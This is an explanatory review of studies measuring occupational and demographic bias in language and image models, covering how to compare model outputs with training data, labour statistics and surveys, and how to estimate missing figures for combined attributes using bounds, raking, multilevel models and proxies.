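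The studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. When researchers compare rankings of jobs, models resemble people's beliefs slightly more than labour figures, as word embeddings did in 2017. But no study here has ruled out poor matching between job titles and official categories, which alone could produce a difference this large.

### Training material as a comparator

Models don't learn from surveys of beliefs or from the workforce itself. They learn from text, or from pictures with captions, and the share of women in that material is a third possible comparator. It divides the gap from the workforce into two parts. If *t* is the share of women among the people in the training material who do a job,

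$$m-w=(m-t)+(t-w)$$

Suppose women make up 30% of the workers in a job, 20% of the people doing it in the training text, and 10% of the people doing it in the model's stories. Half of the 20-point gap between the workforce and the stories was already in the training text, and the model added the other half. Researchers usually call an added imbalance amplification.

Measuring *t* is hard because a large collection mentions a job in many ways, and few of those mentions resemble a prompt. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, showed how much this matters. They studied Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose training pictures and captions are public. For each of 62 jobs they took 500 training pictures whose captions mentioned the job, and generated 500 pictures from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They then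 calculated how much further the generated pictures were from an even split:

$$A=|m-50|-|t-50|$$

On average, the generated pictures were 12.57 percentage points further from an even gender split than the training pictures. For example, women appeared in 25% of the training pictures of engineers but only 10% of the generated ones. However, the prompts never stated a gender, while 59.5% of the training captions did, and caption writers state gender more often when it is unexpected. Among the training pictures of engineers, 40% showed women when the caption stated a gender. When the caption didn't, as in the prompts, 10% showed women, the same share as in the generated pictures.

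Captions and prompts differ in other ways too. In a caption, "president" may mean the head of a basketball team or a business association, while the generator usually drew a national leader. Seshadri and colleagues therefore also selected the captions whose wording was most similar to the prompts.

| Training pictures used for comparison | Amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| Any caption that mentions the job | 12.57 |
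| Captions that don't state a gender | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Captions that meet both conditions | 4.35 |

About two-thirds of the apparent amplification disappears. The rest ranges from 1.11 points for the prompt "A photo of the face of" to 8.72 for "A portrait photo of", so the generator may still amplify somewhat.

Seshadri and colleagues also used the training captions as prompts, which reduced amplification to 0.68 points. Many of these captions state a gender, however, and the generated images nearly always matched it. The better measure is the amplification for captions that leave gender open, which was still small at 2.05 points.

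Under this formula, if women's share fell from 30% to 20% in one job and from 70% to 60% in another, the amplification would be +10 and −10. The average would be zero, even though the generator had reduced women's share in both jobs. Seshadri and colleagues also excluded jobs that changed from majority female to majority male or the reverse. A low average is therefore good evidence against exaggeration, but not against a shift towards one gender.

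Most people still get engineers who are 90% men, because they type short prompts that leave gender open. But the remedy depends on the cause. If the generator amplified its data, developers would need to change how it learns. If it matches the training pictures whose captions leave gender open, they could rewrite captions or add more pictures with such captions.

### From web text to stories

The closest equivalent for language models is *How Far Can Bias Go?* (2024), in which Thaler, Köksal and colleagues studied OLMo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI with publicly searchable training text, called Dolma. For each of 220 jobs, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted male and female words in the sentences that mentioned the job. They then generated more than three million responses from three versions of the model, using prompts such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]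 ...".

In the training text, women's share was below the labour figures for most jobs, and only 28 of the 220 jobs appeared more often with female words than with male ones. The base model, which had learned only from this text, followed it closely but was more lopsided, with an average distance from an even split of 35 points, compared with 25 in the text.

Those ten points may not be real amplification. Besides the mismatch between prompts and training text, the counting methods differed. Thaler and colleagues counted individual words in the text, but in the outputs they counted whole responses and discarded any that contained both male and female words. Suppose 75% of gendered words are male in both places, and each response contains two such words, independent of each other. Then 56% of responses have two male words, 6% have two female words, and the rest are mixed. With the mixed responses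 discarded, 90% of those remaining count as male, even though the outputs have the same proportion of male words as the text. In real responses the words usually refer to the same person and agree, so the effect would be smaller, but still in the direction the study reports. Counting whole passages in the text by the same rule would remove the problem.

The other two versions of the model, which were trained further to follow instructions, both showed more women than the base model. The one with the most training, OLMo 7B Instruct, also showed more women than the labour figures in most jobs. Its average distance from an even split was 25 points, the same as in the web text, but mostly in the opposite direction. The distance fell from 38 points in the base model to 0 in protective services, such as policing, but rose from 2 to 37 in healthcare support. Manual jobs gained the fewest women,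 so jobs kept part of their earlier ranking by share of women.

### Where the extra women come from

These results support Chen and colleagues' suggestion that chatbots' stories have a surplus of women because of the training that makes models helpful and safe. Their own evidence was that GPT-2 XL, unlike GPT-4o, wrote mostly male characters, but the two models also differ in size, age and training text. Thaler and colleagues removed most of those differences by comparing successive versions of one model.

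*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, the October 2026 study of OLMo 3, makes the same kind of comparison in more detail. At each of four training stages, the 7B model generated 2,400 short life stories about people in 15 jobs, from prompts that didn't specify their gender.

The odds ratios for the three later stages (2.31, 2.77 and 3.14) are strong evidence of a rise after the base model, since even the lowest 95% confidence limit is 1.65. Whether each later stage added more women is much less clear, because the intervals overlap heavily (1.72 to 3.11, 1.65 to 4.65, and 2.14 to 4.62). Some of the first jump, to 2.31, could also come from a change of prompt. A base model can only continue a text, so it received the opening of a story, while the later versions received an instruction to write one. Thaler and colleagues' comparison has the same problem.

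The OLMo 3 study then looked for the cause in the 2.1 million example conversations used for fine-tuning. Female words such as "she" and "mother" outnumber male ones by 7.7%, or 2.41 million to 2.24 million. If characters followed that balance, an even split would become 51.9% women, whereas odds of 2.31 would make it 70%. Most mentions of the 15 jobs refer to men. The paper concludes that neither pattern explains the increase.

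That conclusion may rule out the fine-tuning data too quickly. The study labelled the gender of job mentions using only the users' side of each conversation, but fine-tuning normally teaches a model to write the replies. A user might ask for a story about an engineer without stating a gender, and the reply might make the engineer a woman. This count would miss such replies, which would be the most relevant examples. The count of female and male words could include them, but it would mix them with every other kind of conversation in the collection.

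The pairs of better and worse answers used in the next stage could have an effect that a simple count would also miss. For the older OLMo 7B Instruct, both the preferred and the rejected answers contained more male words than female ones, but the average imbalance was smaller in the preferred answers (12.8%) than in the rejected ones (20.4%). This training moves a model towards the preferred answers and away from the rejected ones, so it could make the model mention women more often even though the preferred answers favour male words. Thaler and colleagues suggest this explanation but didn't test it. A direct test would swap the genders in the relevant answers, retrain the model, and check whether the shift reversed.

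The choice of jobs affects how far the OLMo 3 results generalise. The researchers chose the 15 jobs partly by running a preliminary test of the base model. The set includes mostly male jobs that the model made female, as well as mostly male and mostly female jobs where the model matched the real majority. It has no group of mostly female jobs that the model made male. The average gap between the model's outputs and the workforce in these jobs may therefore overstate the surplus of women, as the paper acknowledges. This affects the increase from one stage to the next less, because every stage used the same jobs.

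Later training can't be the whole explanation, because even the base model exceeded the labour figures in nearly all of the 84 jobs in a wider check. Thaler and colleagues found the opposite in the older base model. The prompts may explain the difference, since the OLMo 3 study asked for missing details "(for example: name, gender, ethnicity)", which draws attention to gender, and the older study didn't. Or the newer training text may already contain stories by earlier chatbots, most of whose characters were women. Giving both base models the same prompts would show whether the difference comes from the wording or the models.

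## Finding out whether figures exist for combined attributes

Most of the comparisons so far need only the share of women in a job. That share can be right while combined attributes, such as gender and ethnicity together, are badly wrong. Suppose a model writes 100 stories about an engineer, and 50 of the engineers are women and 50 are Black. If every Black engineer is a man, none of the engineers is a Black woman, and you couldn't tell this from the two percentages.

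To measure that gap, a researcher needs the share of real engineers who are Black women. Such figures are much scarcer than figures for women overall, and for some combinations of attributes nobody has collected them.

### How quickly the groups shrink

The table divides registered nurses, one of the largest US occupations, by gender, then ethnicity, then religion. The first two rows come from the 2025 labour survey. The other two are estimates, calculated from the Asian share of the whole workforce (7%) and the Muslim share of all US residents (1.2%) as if these traits were unrelated to each other and to nursing. These estimates show the scale but are not accurate enough to use as base rates.

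| Group | Workers | Number in one month's survey sample | Margin of error on a 50% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All registered nurses | 3,528,000 | 1,180 | ±2 points |
| Men | 448,000 | 150 | ±5 points |
| Asian men | 31,000 | 10 | ±19 points |
| Muslim Asian men | 370 | Usually none | Meaningless |

The sample sizes assume that the survey reaches about one worker in 3,000. The margins of error are rough because they use the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2006 formula for yearly averages.

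An even split among 50,000 workers, the minimum for a percentage in the bureau's occupation table, has a margin of about ±15 points by the same formula. The threshold therefore removes the worst estimates but doesn't make the rest precise. It applies to the size of the group being divided, not the resulting share, so the table can show 0.0% women for brickmasons. Under this rule, the bureau could publish the ethnic mix of male nurses, but not the religions of Asian male nurses, even if it asked about religion. A researcher who enters one of the table's dashes as zero will create a false gap.

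Thresholds can reduce the number of occupations a study can cover. When van der Linden and colleagues compared men's and women's pay, the threshold applied separately to full-time workers of each sex, so only 25 of their 41 occupations had the figures they needed.

### Four reasons for a missing figure

| Reason | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody asked the question | The US labour survey doesn't ask about religion | The questionnaire |
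| No published table combines the answers | The US occupation table gives the shares of women and of Black workers separately | Other tables, then individual records |
| The group is too small | Asian men in nursing | The publication threshold and the sample size |
| The categories differ from the model's | A model labels a persona "Hispanic", while the survey would count the same person as Hispanic and White | The definitions in the table's notes |

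A missing combination is often the easiest of these to fix. The US Census Bureau releases anonymised individual records from the labour survey and from the much larger American Community Survey, whose yearly public file covers about 1% of the population. If there are 31,000 Asian male nurses, that file contains about 310 of them, compared with ten in a month of the labour survey. Both include occupation, sex, race and Hispanic ethnicity, so anyone with basic statistical software can estimate the share of Black women among engineers. Larger files wouldn't help with religion, because neither survey includes a question about it.

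### GPT-2 and combined attributes, 2021

Kirk and colleagues ran into most of these problems in their study of 396,000 GPT-2 completions. About half came from 28 prompts such as "The Muslim woman works as a ...", each repeated 7,000 times. Each prompt combined "man" or "woman" with one of four ethnicities, five religions, two sexualities or two political leanings, except for two that gave only the gender. The other 200,000 completions came from 200 prompts that began with a first name popular in some part of the world.

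The researchers then fitted 262 regressions to test whether combinations of attributes had effects beyond those of each attribute alone. There is no interaction if the separate effects of "Black" and "woman" predict the jobs GPT-2 gives for "Black woman". Gender had a significant effect in 59% to 71% of the regressions, depending on the other attribute. Interactions were significant in 26% to 31%, well above the 5% expected by chance. But they affected the jobs much less than gender did, improving the fit by only about 0.4 percentage points on average, compared with about 3.3 for gender.

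These results come from comparing GPT-2's outputs with one another, which requires no official statistics. Comparing the outputs with the US workforce does require them, and Kirk and colleagues could do this only for gender and ethnicity because they found no consistent, detailed figures on occupation by religion, sexuality or political affiliation.

Even that comparison needed their correction for sending equal numbers of prompts. Each of the eight combinations of gender and ethnicity made up 12.5% of the artificial workforce, so the scaling factor for a combination *c* is

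$$\gamma(c)=\frac{G(c)\,E(c)}{0.125}$$

*G* is the share of the real workforce with that gender, and *E* is the share with that ethnicity. The factor is 0.47 × 0.065 / 0.125 = 0.24 for Asian women and 3.29 for White men, so one completion about a White man counts as much as 13 or 14 completions about Asian women.

### What the "true" shares rest on

Kirk and colleagues compared the adjusted results with what they call the ground truth. They explain in their appendix that the labour data had no breakdown of gender by ethnicity, so they assumed that the proportion of women was equal across ethnicities. The "true" share of Black women among nurses is therefore an estimate rather than a published figure, calculated by multiplying the share of nurses who are women by the share who are Black.

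The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a table that combines sex with race and ethnicity, so the assumption can be checked for broad groups of occupations. The percentages of women below are calculated from the table's 2024 figures.

| Occupations | All workers | White | Black | Asian | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 47% | 46% | 52% | 47% | 44% |
| Management, business and finance | 46% | 44% | 55% | 46% | 45% |
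| Professional | 57% | 58% | 65% | 47% | 60% |
| Service | 57% | 57% | 60% | 61% | 56% |

The assumption that gender and race are independent works fairly well for service jobs and badly for professional ones, where women are 65% of Black workers but 47% of Asian workers. Multiplying the separate shares would make Asian women 6.3% of all professionals. The actual figure is 5.2%, so the estimate overstates the size of the group by about a fifth.

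The small size of these groups also undermines one of the paper's conclusions. Kirk and colleagues say that GPT-2 predicts the split by gender and ethnicity accurately, especially for Asian and Black workers. Their evidence is the mean squared error, which is 0.0004 for Asian women, 0.0013 for Black women and 0.0182 for White women. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 2, 4 and 13 percentage points. But Asian women are only about 3% of the workforce, so a model that predicted no Asian women in any job would usually be wrong by only a few points.

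The rank correlations in the appendix, which don't depend on group size, lead to the opposite conclusion. They are 0.43 for Asian women, 0.50 for Black women and 0.66 for White women, so GPT-2 was worst at ordering jobs by their share of Asian women. The scaling factor also makes the model look more accurate than it is, because it brings in each group's real size from the labour statistics. A model that ignored the word "Asian" would still produce a realistic number of Asian women overall.

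The assumption matters less where the gaps are very large. GPT-2's share of Hispanic women among cleaners, housekeepers and maids was 34 points below the estimate. Men are a small minority in the matching official category, so the true share of Hispanic women must be far less than 34 points from the estimate, whatever their ethnic mix.

### Buddhist monks

For religion, Kirk and colleagues had no official figures to multiply, but they showed that one of GPT-2's results was implausible. GPT-2 assigned the job of monk to 4% of Buddhist men. The United States has an estimated 3.75 million Buddhists and about 1,000 Buddhist centres and monasteries. If half of the Buddhists are men, 4% of them would be 75,000 monks, or about 75 for each centre or monastery.

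This calculation treats boys and retired men as workers. If only half of the men had jobs, each centre would still need 37 or 38 monks, which is hard to believe. Kirk and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 probably links practising a religion too strongly with working for one.

They also suggest another explanation. Writers don't usually call someone "the Buddhist man" unless his religion matters to the story, so the prompt may hint at a religious job. The results for first names fit this explanation. When the prompt gave only a name, "writer" and "consultant" were GPT-2's two most common jobs for both women and men from every region.

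### Race and Hispanic ethnicity overlap

US labour statistics count Hispanic ethnicity separately from race, so a Hispanic worker can be of any race. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent distribution of employed people in nonagricultural industries* for 2025, 75.5% of the 161.3 million workers outside farming were White, 12.9% Black, 7.6% Asian and 19.9% Hispanic, which adds up to 115.9%.

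The three races alone add up to 95.9% because the table doesn't show every race, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics notes. The remaining 4.1% includes Native Americans, Pacific Islanders and people who report more than one race.

Kirk and colleagues' scaling factors have the same overlap. Their four ethnicity shares add up to 114%, so some Hispanic workers count twice in the artificial workforce.

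The overlap causes a bigger problem in the persona study by van der Linden and colleagues. They report that roughly 33% of cooks in the official data have "multi-race identifiers", while the four language models gave such labels to almost none. They describe this as a near-complete erasure of mixed-race identity. Their appendix calculates the multiracial share of an occupation by adding the four official percentages and subtracting 100:

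$$\text{multiracial}=\max(0,\;W+B+A+H-100)$$

If *O* is the percentage of workers outside the three listed races, then *W* + *B* + *A* is 100 − *O*, and the formula reduces to

$$H-O$$

For the whole workforce, that is 19.9 − 4.1, or 15.8%. The 33% for cooks therefore means that the Hispanic share of cooks is 33 points larger than the share outside the three races. It doesn't measure how many cooks belong to more than one race. Those cooks are counted in *O*, so a larger share of them would lower the "multiracial" figure.

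According to the appendix, the overlap comes largely from Hispanic workers who also report a race, and "multi-race" should be understood in that sense. This caveat is fair, but it means the overlap no longer supports the claim about mixed-race identity. For comparison, only 4.1% of US residents in the 2020 census were non-Hispanic people of two or more races.

### How much of the White shortfall is real?

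The same study found that the share of personas who were White was on average about 31 percentage points below the official share of White workers. Some of that shortfall must come from a difference in categories. Fewer than 1% of the personas had more than one label, so a persona labelled Hispanic almost never counted as White, whereas the official figures count most Hispanic workers as White too. Even if a model's personas matched the real workforce exactly, it would therefore appear to produce too few White workers.

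The study's averages give a first estimate of the double counting. White personas were 31 points short and Black personas 9 points short, while Hispanic personas were 17 points over and Asian personas 12 points over, for a total of −11. If the categories didn't overlap and no labels fell outside the four groups, these gaps would add up to zero, because every extra person in one group would mean one fewer in another. Double counting therefore accounts for about 11 points of the shortfall, probably mostly among White workers.

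A second estimate uses a table in which the White and Hispanic groups don't overlap. In this table, from the CDC, the US public health agency, 58.5% of workers are White and not Hispanic, 17 points below the 75.5% in the labour statistics. The difference is approximate because the table comes from a different survey and includes people who recently lost their jobs.

Together, these estimates suggest that overlapping categories explain between a third and just over half of the 31 points. The rest appears to be real, and in some jobs nearly all of the difference is. Among Mistral's biologists, the White share was 84 points too low and the Asian share 87 points too high, which overlapping categories can't explain.

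A researcher can avoid the problem by giving personas separate fields for race and Hispanic ethnicity, as the survey does, or by using official figures for categories that don't overlap. Zheng and colleagues took the second approach in their benchmark, AP-Bench, where the US target is 18.7% Hispanic and 57.8% non-Hispanic White.

### Religion and sexual orientation

AP-Bench also shows how much official and survey data exists beyond gender. Zheng and colleagues looked for usable figures on residents in 12 places.

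| Attribute | Places with usable figures |
|---|---|
| Sex, male or female | All 12 |
| Religion | 11 (all except China) |
| Sexual orientation | 6 (Australia, Brazil, Canada, England and Wales, New Zealand, United States) |
| Race or ethnicity | 5 (Brazil, Canada, England and Wales, South Africa, United States) |

Only Brazil, Canada, England and Wales, and the United States have figures for all four attributes. These figures describe each attribute separately and cover residents, not the people in a particular job. Zheng and colleagues say that a target for combined attributes can't be obtained by combining the separate targets. The same objection applies to Kirk and colleagues' multiplication.

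Even when figures exist, their categories may not match the words a model uses. The religious categories for India have no entry for Sikhs, so a Sikh doctor falls under "other religions", at 2.5%. In Brazil's census, 45% of people are "parda", roughly meaning brown or mixed, and 10% are "preta", meaning black. If a model calls a teacher Afro-Brazilian, a researcher can't tell which category to use.

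Zheng and colleagues kept a combination of place, role and format only if every model produced at least 20 usable labels in 30 outputs. For religion, 131 of 132 combinations passed, and for sexual orientation, 69 of 72 did, but only 28 of 60 passed for race or ethnicity. The other 32 failed mainly because some models didn't state the character's race or ethnicity often enough in a form that matched the official categories.

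In the United States, the figures on religion come from Pew Research Center, a private organisation. Those on sexual orientation come from the government's National Health Interview Survey, in which 94.3% of adults were heterosexual in 2024. Such a survey is too small to describe individual jobs. A sample of 30,000 adults would include about 1,700 who weren't heterosexual, an average of about three for each of the 567 occupations in the labour table that Kirk and colleagues used.

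England and Wales have much better data, because the 2021 census asked about religion, sexual orientation and occupation on the same form. It found that 6.9% of those who answered the religion question were Muslim, and that 3.4% of those who answered the sexual orientation question weren't heterosexual. The Office for National Statistics has an online tool for combining census answers, though it withholds results when small counts might identify someone. The tool is a good place to start looking for figures such as the share of doctors who are Muslim women. The data don't cover Scotland or Northern Ireland, which hold their own censuses, and they will become more dated until the next census, due in 2031.

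### Gender identity and non-binary people

The 2021 census in England and Wales also asked people aged 16 and over whether their gender identity was the same as their sex registered at birth. About 0.5% said it was different, and 0.06% wrote that they were non-binary. The Office for National Statistics later reclassified these results as "official statistics in development", because some people seemed to have misunderstood the question.

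A few mistaken answers can make the figure for such a small group very inaccurate. If 0.2% of all respondents had wrongly said that their identity was different, they would make up two-fifths of the 0.5% who gave that answer. The errors would also distort any breakdown by occupation, since people who misread the question may do different jobs from those who understood it.

The US occupation table has figures only for men and women, so van der Linden and colleagues had to leave non-binary people out of their comparison. Better federal data looks unlikely for now, because a January 2025 executive order directed agencies not to request gender identity on their forms.

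Some models invent far more non-binary people than any official figure would suggest. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five language models 826 sets of answers to a personality questionnaire. They asked each model to invent a person to match each set, with details including gender and sexual orientation. Across ten repetitions, 29% of GPT-4o's personas were non-binary, compared with 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and close to zero for GPT-3.5 and two Llama models.

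No population figure exactly matches these personas, who were mostly around 30 and living in large US cities. But even if the British census had missed nine out of ten non-binary people, the true share would be 0.6%, so 29% is far too high to reflect the population. The study doesn't show what GPT-4o would do if the prompt named an occupation, because the personas came from personality answers alone.

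Amidei and colleagues also changed the personality answers to give the highest possible score for psychoticism, which psychologists associate with aggression and antisocial behaviour. The non-binary share rose to 89% for GPT-4o and 97% for Claude, but stayed below 1% for the other three models. The researchers know of no evidence linking this trait to LGBTQ+ people and warn that the models may be treating a minority identity as a disorder. The increase is a stronger reason for concern than the original 29%, and it doesn't depend on a base rate because only the personality answers changed.

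The unaltered personas also suggest a problem with combined attributes. Of GPT-4o's personas, 29.9% were LGBTQ+ and 29.2% were non-binary. Both figures were 3.2% for Claude and 0.1% for GPT-3.5. Most likely, nearly all the LGBTQ+ personas were the non-binary ones, which would leave almost no gay, lesbian or bisexual men and women. Separate totals can't prove this, but a table of the personas by gender and sexual orientation would show whether it's true.

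## What can be measured when no reliable figure exists

If nobody publishes the share of engineers who are Black women, a researcher can still calculate upper and lower bounds for it, estimate it, use a substitute, or run a comparison that doesn't need it. Some of these options require much stronger assumptions than others. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) describes the trade-off as a "Law of Decreasing Credibility", meaning that a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it get stronger. It therefore makes sense to start with the option that assumes least.

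### Bounds from separate totals

Suppose an occupation is 20% women and 10% Black. The share of Black women must be between 0%, if all the Black workers are men, and 10%, if they are all women. If gender and ethnicity were unrelated in this job, the share would be 20% of 10%, or 2%. Kirk and colleagues used this assumption to estimate the same kind of missing figure.

Suppose that 6% of a model's characters in this job are Black women. That is three times the independence estimate, but we can't tell whether it is too high, too low or accurate, because the real share could be 6% or higher. A share of 12% would be at least two points too high, because the real share can't exceed 10%.

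In general, if $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of two groups, the share $p_{AB}$ that belongs to both satisfies

$$\max(0,\;p_A+p_B-1)\;\le\;p_{AB}\;\le\;\min(p_A,\;p_B)$$

The shares of two groups in an occupation set a minimum and a maximum for their overlap, which statisticians call Fréchet bounds. The minimum is above zero when the two shares add up to more than 100%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that 87.9% of nurses were women and 14.5% were Black in 2022. Those shares add up to 102.4%, so between 2.4% and 14.5% of nurses were Black women. A model that never writes a nurse as a Black woman is therefore below the workforce share, even though the exact share is unknown.

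The bounds do not account for sampling error. An output share of 12% from 100 stories has a margin of error of about ±6 points, so the model's long-run share could easily be under 10%. Distinguishing 12% from 10% takes about 1,000 stories.

Bounds help even less when the prompt names the ethnicity. If Black women are between 0% and 10% of an occupation that is 10% Black, women could be anywhere from 0% to 100% of its Black workers. A model asked for "a Black engineer" could therefore produce any share of women and stay within the bounds. The bounds are slightly more useful for nurses, since women must be at least 17% of Black nurses.

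More detailed totals can narrow the range. Suppose half the workers in the first occupation live in the South, where 18% of them are Black and 5% are women, and half live elsewhere, where 2% are Black and 35% are women. Overall, the workers are still 10% Black and 20% women. But Black women can be at most 5% of the southern workers and 2% of the others, or 3.5% overall, so an output share of 6% would be too high. These figures are deliberately extreme. If both regions had the same mix, splitting the workers by region would not narrow the range.

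*Bounding MrP* (Marbach, 2026) extends this reasoning to any number of overlapping tables. A computer finds the largest and smallest answers possible across all combined tables that fit the known totals. The researcher can also rule out impossible groups, such as children under ten with doctorates. Marbach applied the method to Swiss referendums, where the bounds were narrow enough to distinguish areas with higher support from those with lower support.

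Bounds can also be too wide to catch a serious error. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) examines the share of people in a US survey with both credit-card debt and a car loan. The separate totals for each debt allowed anything from 0% to 40.6%, and the actual figure was 28.0%. The estimate was 21.2% if the two debts were assumed to be unrelated among people who gave the same answer about owning investments. A commercial prediction model called Jev gave 16.1%, which was 12 points too low but still within the bounds, so the bounds alone could not have exposed the error.

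### Pooling years of survey records

When a survey covers all the attributes but has too few respondents in a single year, the most straightforward estimate comes from combining individual records from several years. To estimate Black women's share of an occupation, the researcher adds up their survey weights and divides by the total weight of all workers in that occupation.

Five years of the American Community Survey would include about 1,550 Asian male nurses, the group discussed in the previous section, instead of the 310 in one year. If they were a simple random sample, the margin of error on a 50% share would fall from ±5.6 points to ±2.5.

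Pooling five years of data assumes that the share stayed about the same. If it rose steadily from 4% to 8% over that time, the pooled estimate would be 6%, two percentage points too low for the latest year, and a larger sample wouldn't correct the error. Plotting each year separately may reveal a trend, though random variation can obscure it in a small group.

Two years of the Current Population Survey provide much less than twice the information of one, because the survey returns to the same households. About half of the households in any month were also in the sample a year earlier. Most of their members will have the same gender and ethnicity as before, and many will have the same job. The American Community Survey avoids this problem by not returning to the same address within five years.

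### Fitting a table to known totals

Sometimes a researcher knows the totals for an occupation but has a combined table only for a broader group of jobs. Iterative proportional fitting, also called raking, adjusts the broader table until it matches the occupation's totals.

Suppose that among 100 workers in the broader group, 8 are Black women, 4 are Black men, 44 are other women and 44 are other men. The occupation is 10% Black and 20% women. The researcher first scales the two Black groups so that they add up to 10, and the other two groups so that they add up to 90. Next, the researcher scales the two groups of women to add up to 20 and the two groups of men to add up to 80. This changes the ethnic totals, so the researcher repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

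| Step | Black women | Black men | Other women | Other men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broader group | 8.0 | 4.0 | 44.0 | 44.0 |
| Match ethnic totals | 6.7 | 3.3 | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| Match gender totals | 2.6 | 5.5 | 17.4 | 74.5 |
| Match ethnic totals again | 3.2 | 6.8 | 17.1 | 72.9 |
| Final table | 3.2 | 6.8 | 16.8 | 73.2 |

The estimate is 3.2%. Scaling changes the totals but not the odds ratio. In both the first and last rows, the odds that a worker is a woman are twice as high among Black workers as among other workers. The method assumes that the broader group's ratio also holds in the occupation.

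Starting with four equal numbers instead would give 2%, the independence estimate. As *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling* (2007) explains, raking keeps interactions as small as the available data allow. It therefore can't reveal an association that the starting table lacks. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) describes this problem in a set of invented survey respondents whose attributes a program had assigned independently. Raking restored the totals for each attribute but could not supply the missing evidence about how the attributes combine.

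Another problem is that if the survey behind the starting table happened to reach no Black women, the estimate for them stays at zero however often the researcher scales it. *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors* (2019) also warns that raking on many attributes at once can produce unstable estimates.

The best safeguard is to vary the odds ratio. In this example, a ratio of 0.5 gives 1.2% and a ratio of 4 gives 4.5%. For 6% to be correct, the ratio would have to be about 8, with women making up 60% of the Black workers and 16% of the others. The ratio among US professionals in 2024 was only about 1.5. Unless this occupation is very unusual, a researcher could reasonably say that a model with 6% probably shows too many Black women, a conclusion the bounds alone would not support.

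Agreement with an independence estimate can also be misleading, because some developers assume independence when they build personas. The Korean persona data that Song and Hong audited came from NVIDIA, which acknowledges in its documentation that it assumed independence for some combinations of attributes. An auditor who made the same assumption would find that the data matched the estimate, even if both were wrong.

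### Multilevel models with poststratification

When no survey of an occupation has asked about an attribute, a researcher can estimate how common it is from a survey of the general population. Political scientists use multilevel regression with poststratification to estimate opinion in places where a national survey reached few people, and the same method works for occupations.

To estimate the share of nurses who are Muslim women, a researcher first fits a model to a survey that asked about religion. The model predicts the chance that someone is Muslim from their gender, ethnicity, age and broad type of job. It is "multilevel" because it combines evidence from a small group with evidence from larger ones. The fewer respondents a group has, or the fewer Muslims among them, the more the model relies on the general pattern. Ordinary poststratification doesn't draw on larger groups in this way,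 so it needs at least one respondent in every group, as *Multilevel calibration weighting for survey data* (2021) notes.

The researcher then counts how many nurses belong to each group and takes the weighted sum:

$$\theta=\sum_c \pi_c\,y_c$$

Here $\pi_c$ is the share of all nurses who belong to group *c*, and $y_c$ is the predicted chance that a member of that group is Muslim. Suppose Asian women are 8% of nurses and other women are 79%, and the model predicts that 6% of the Asian women and 0.8% of the other women are Muslim. Muslim women would then be 0.08 × 6% + 0.79 × 0.8%, or about 1.1% of nurses.

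The weak point is the assumption that nurses resemble other people of the same gender, ethnicity, age and type of job. Many Asian nurses in the United States come from the Philippines, a mostly Catholic country, so a prediction based on Asian women in general would probably be too high. The model relies on general patterns where data are thin, so it tends to miss what is unusual about a small group in one job, which may be what the audit is about.

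The method also needs a combined table of nurses by gender, ethnicity and age. If that is missing too, researchers often build one by raking. Marbach points out that they usually ignore the uncertainty this adds, so their published intervals are too narrow. Marbach's bounds show how much the missing table could affect the result. If the bounds are narrow, the assumptions used to build the table hardly matter.

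### Proxies

A proxy replaces the attribute with something that official sources do record. The American Community Survey has no question about sexual orientation, but it records whether someone lives with a same-sex spouse or partner. A researcher can therefore use workers in same-sex couples as a proxy for gay and lesbian workers.

Counting workers who live with a same-sex partner misses everyone who is single or lives apart from a partner. If 1% of the workers in a job live with a same-sex partner, the share who are gay or lesbian could be 2% or 3%, depending on whether half or a third of gay and lesbian workers live with a partner. The proportion who do probably differs between jobs, since some have younger workers or keep people away from home. The proxy also counts bisexual people as gay or lesbian if they live with a same-sex partner, and leaves them out otherwise.

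Recording errors can also inflate the count of same-sex couples. Suppose 1% of couples are same-sex, and the survey records the wrong sex for one partner in 0.2% of different-sex couples. About one in six of the apparent same-sex couples would then be a man and a woman. A proxy like this can support a claim about a very large gap, such as when a model makes a third of all plumbers gay, but not a claim about a gap of two or three percentage points.

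### Small groups within one survey

A survey that asked about every attribute would need no proxy, but it would have too few respondents in some groups. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) estimates that one wave of a major US panel contains about thirty Black Republicans. Their August 2026 study shows how much a researcher can still learn from such groups.

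In one study, researchers used 15 waves of Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, each with between 2,524 and 10,221 respondents. They divided the respondents by age, gender, race, income, party, religion and education, and kept every group with at least 20 people. This gave 31 groups defined by one attribute, 405 by two and 1,355 by three. They calculated how each group answered each question, and asked eight language models to predict the answers of 1,000 imaginary people with the same attributes. The questions were about opinions and experiences, not occupations.

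Models given two attributes mostly behaved as if they had been given one. Rennard and Xypolopoulos reasoned that if a model used both attributes, its error would be the sum of the errors it makes for each alone. In 75% to 82% of cases, depending on the model, the error for a single attribute matched the observed error better than the sum did. The figure was 78% for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 40% in simulations of a model that combined the attributes and 84% in simulations of one that ignored one of them. With three attributes, the sum of all three errors was the best match in only 8% to 10% of cases. The models were especially likely to ignore race and religion, which affect real people's answers most.

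The results are a strong argument against asking a language model for a missing figure, because simple arithmetic was more accurate. Rennard and Xypolopoulos estimated a combined group's answers by adding the real answers of each single-attribute group and subtracting those of the whole population. On average, about 6% of people would have had to change their answers for the estimate to match the real combined group, compared with 24% for GPT-4o-mini's predictions. This also supports multilevel models, which assume that a combined group's characteristics come mostly from its individual attributes. It is not yet known whether jobs follow the same pattern.

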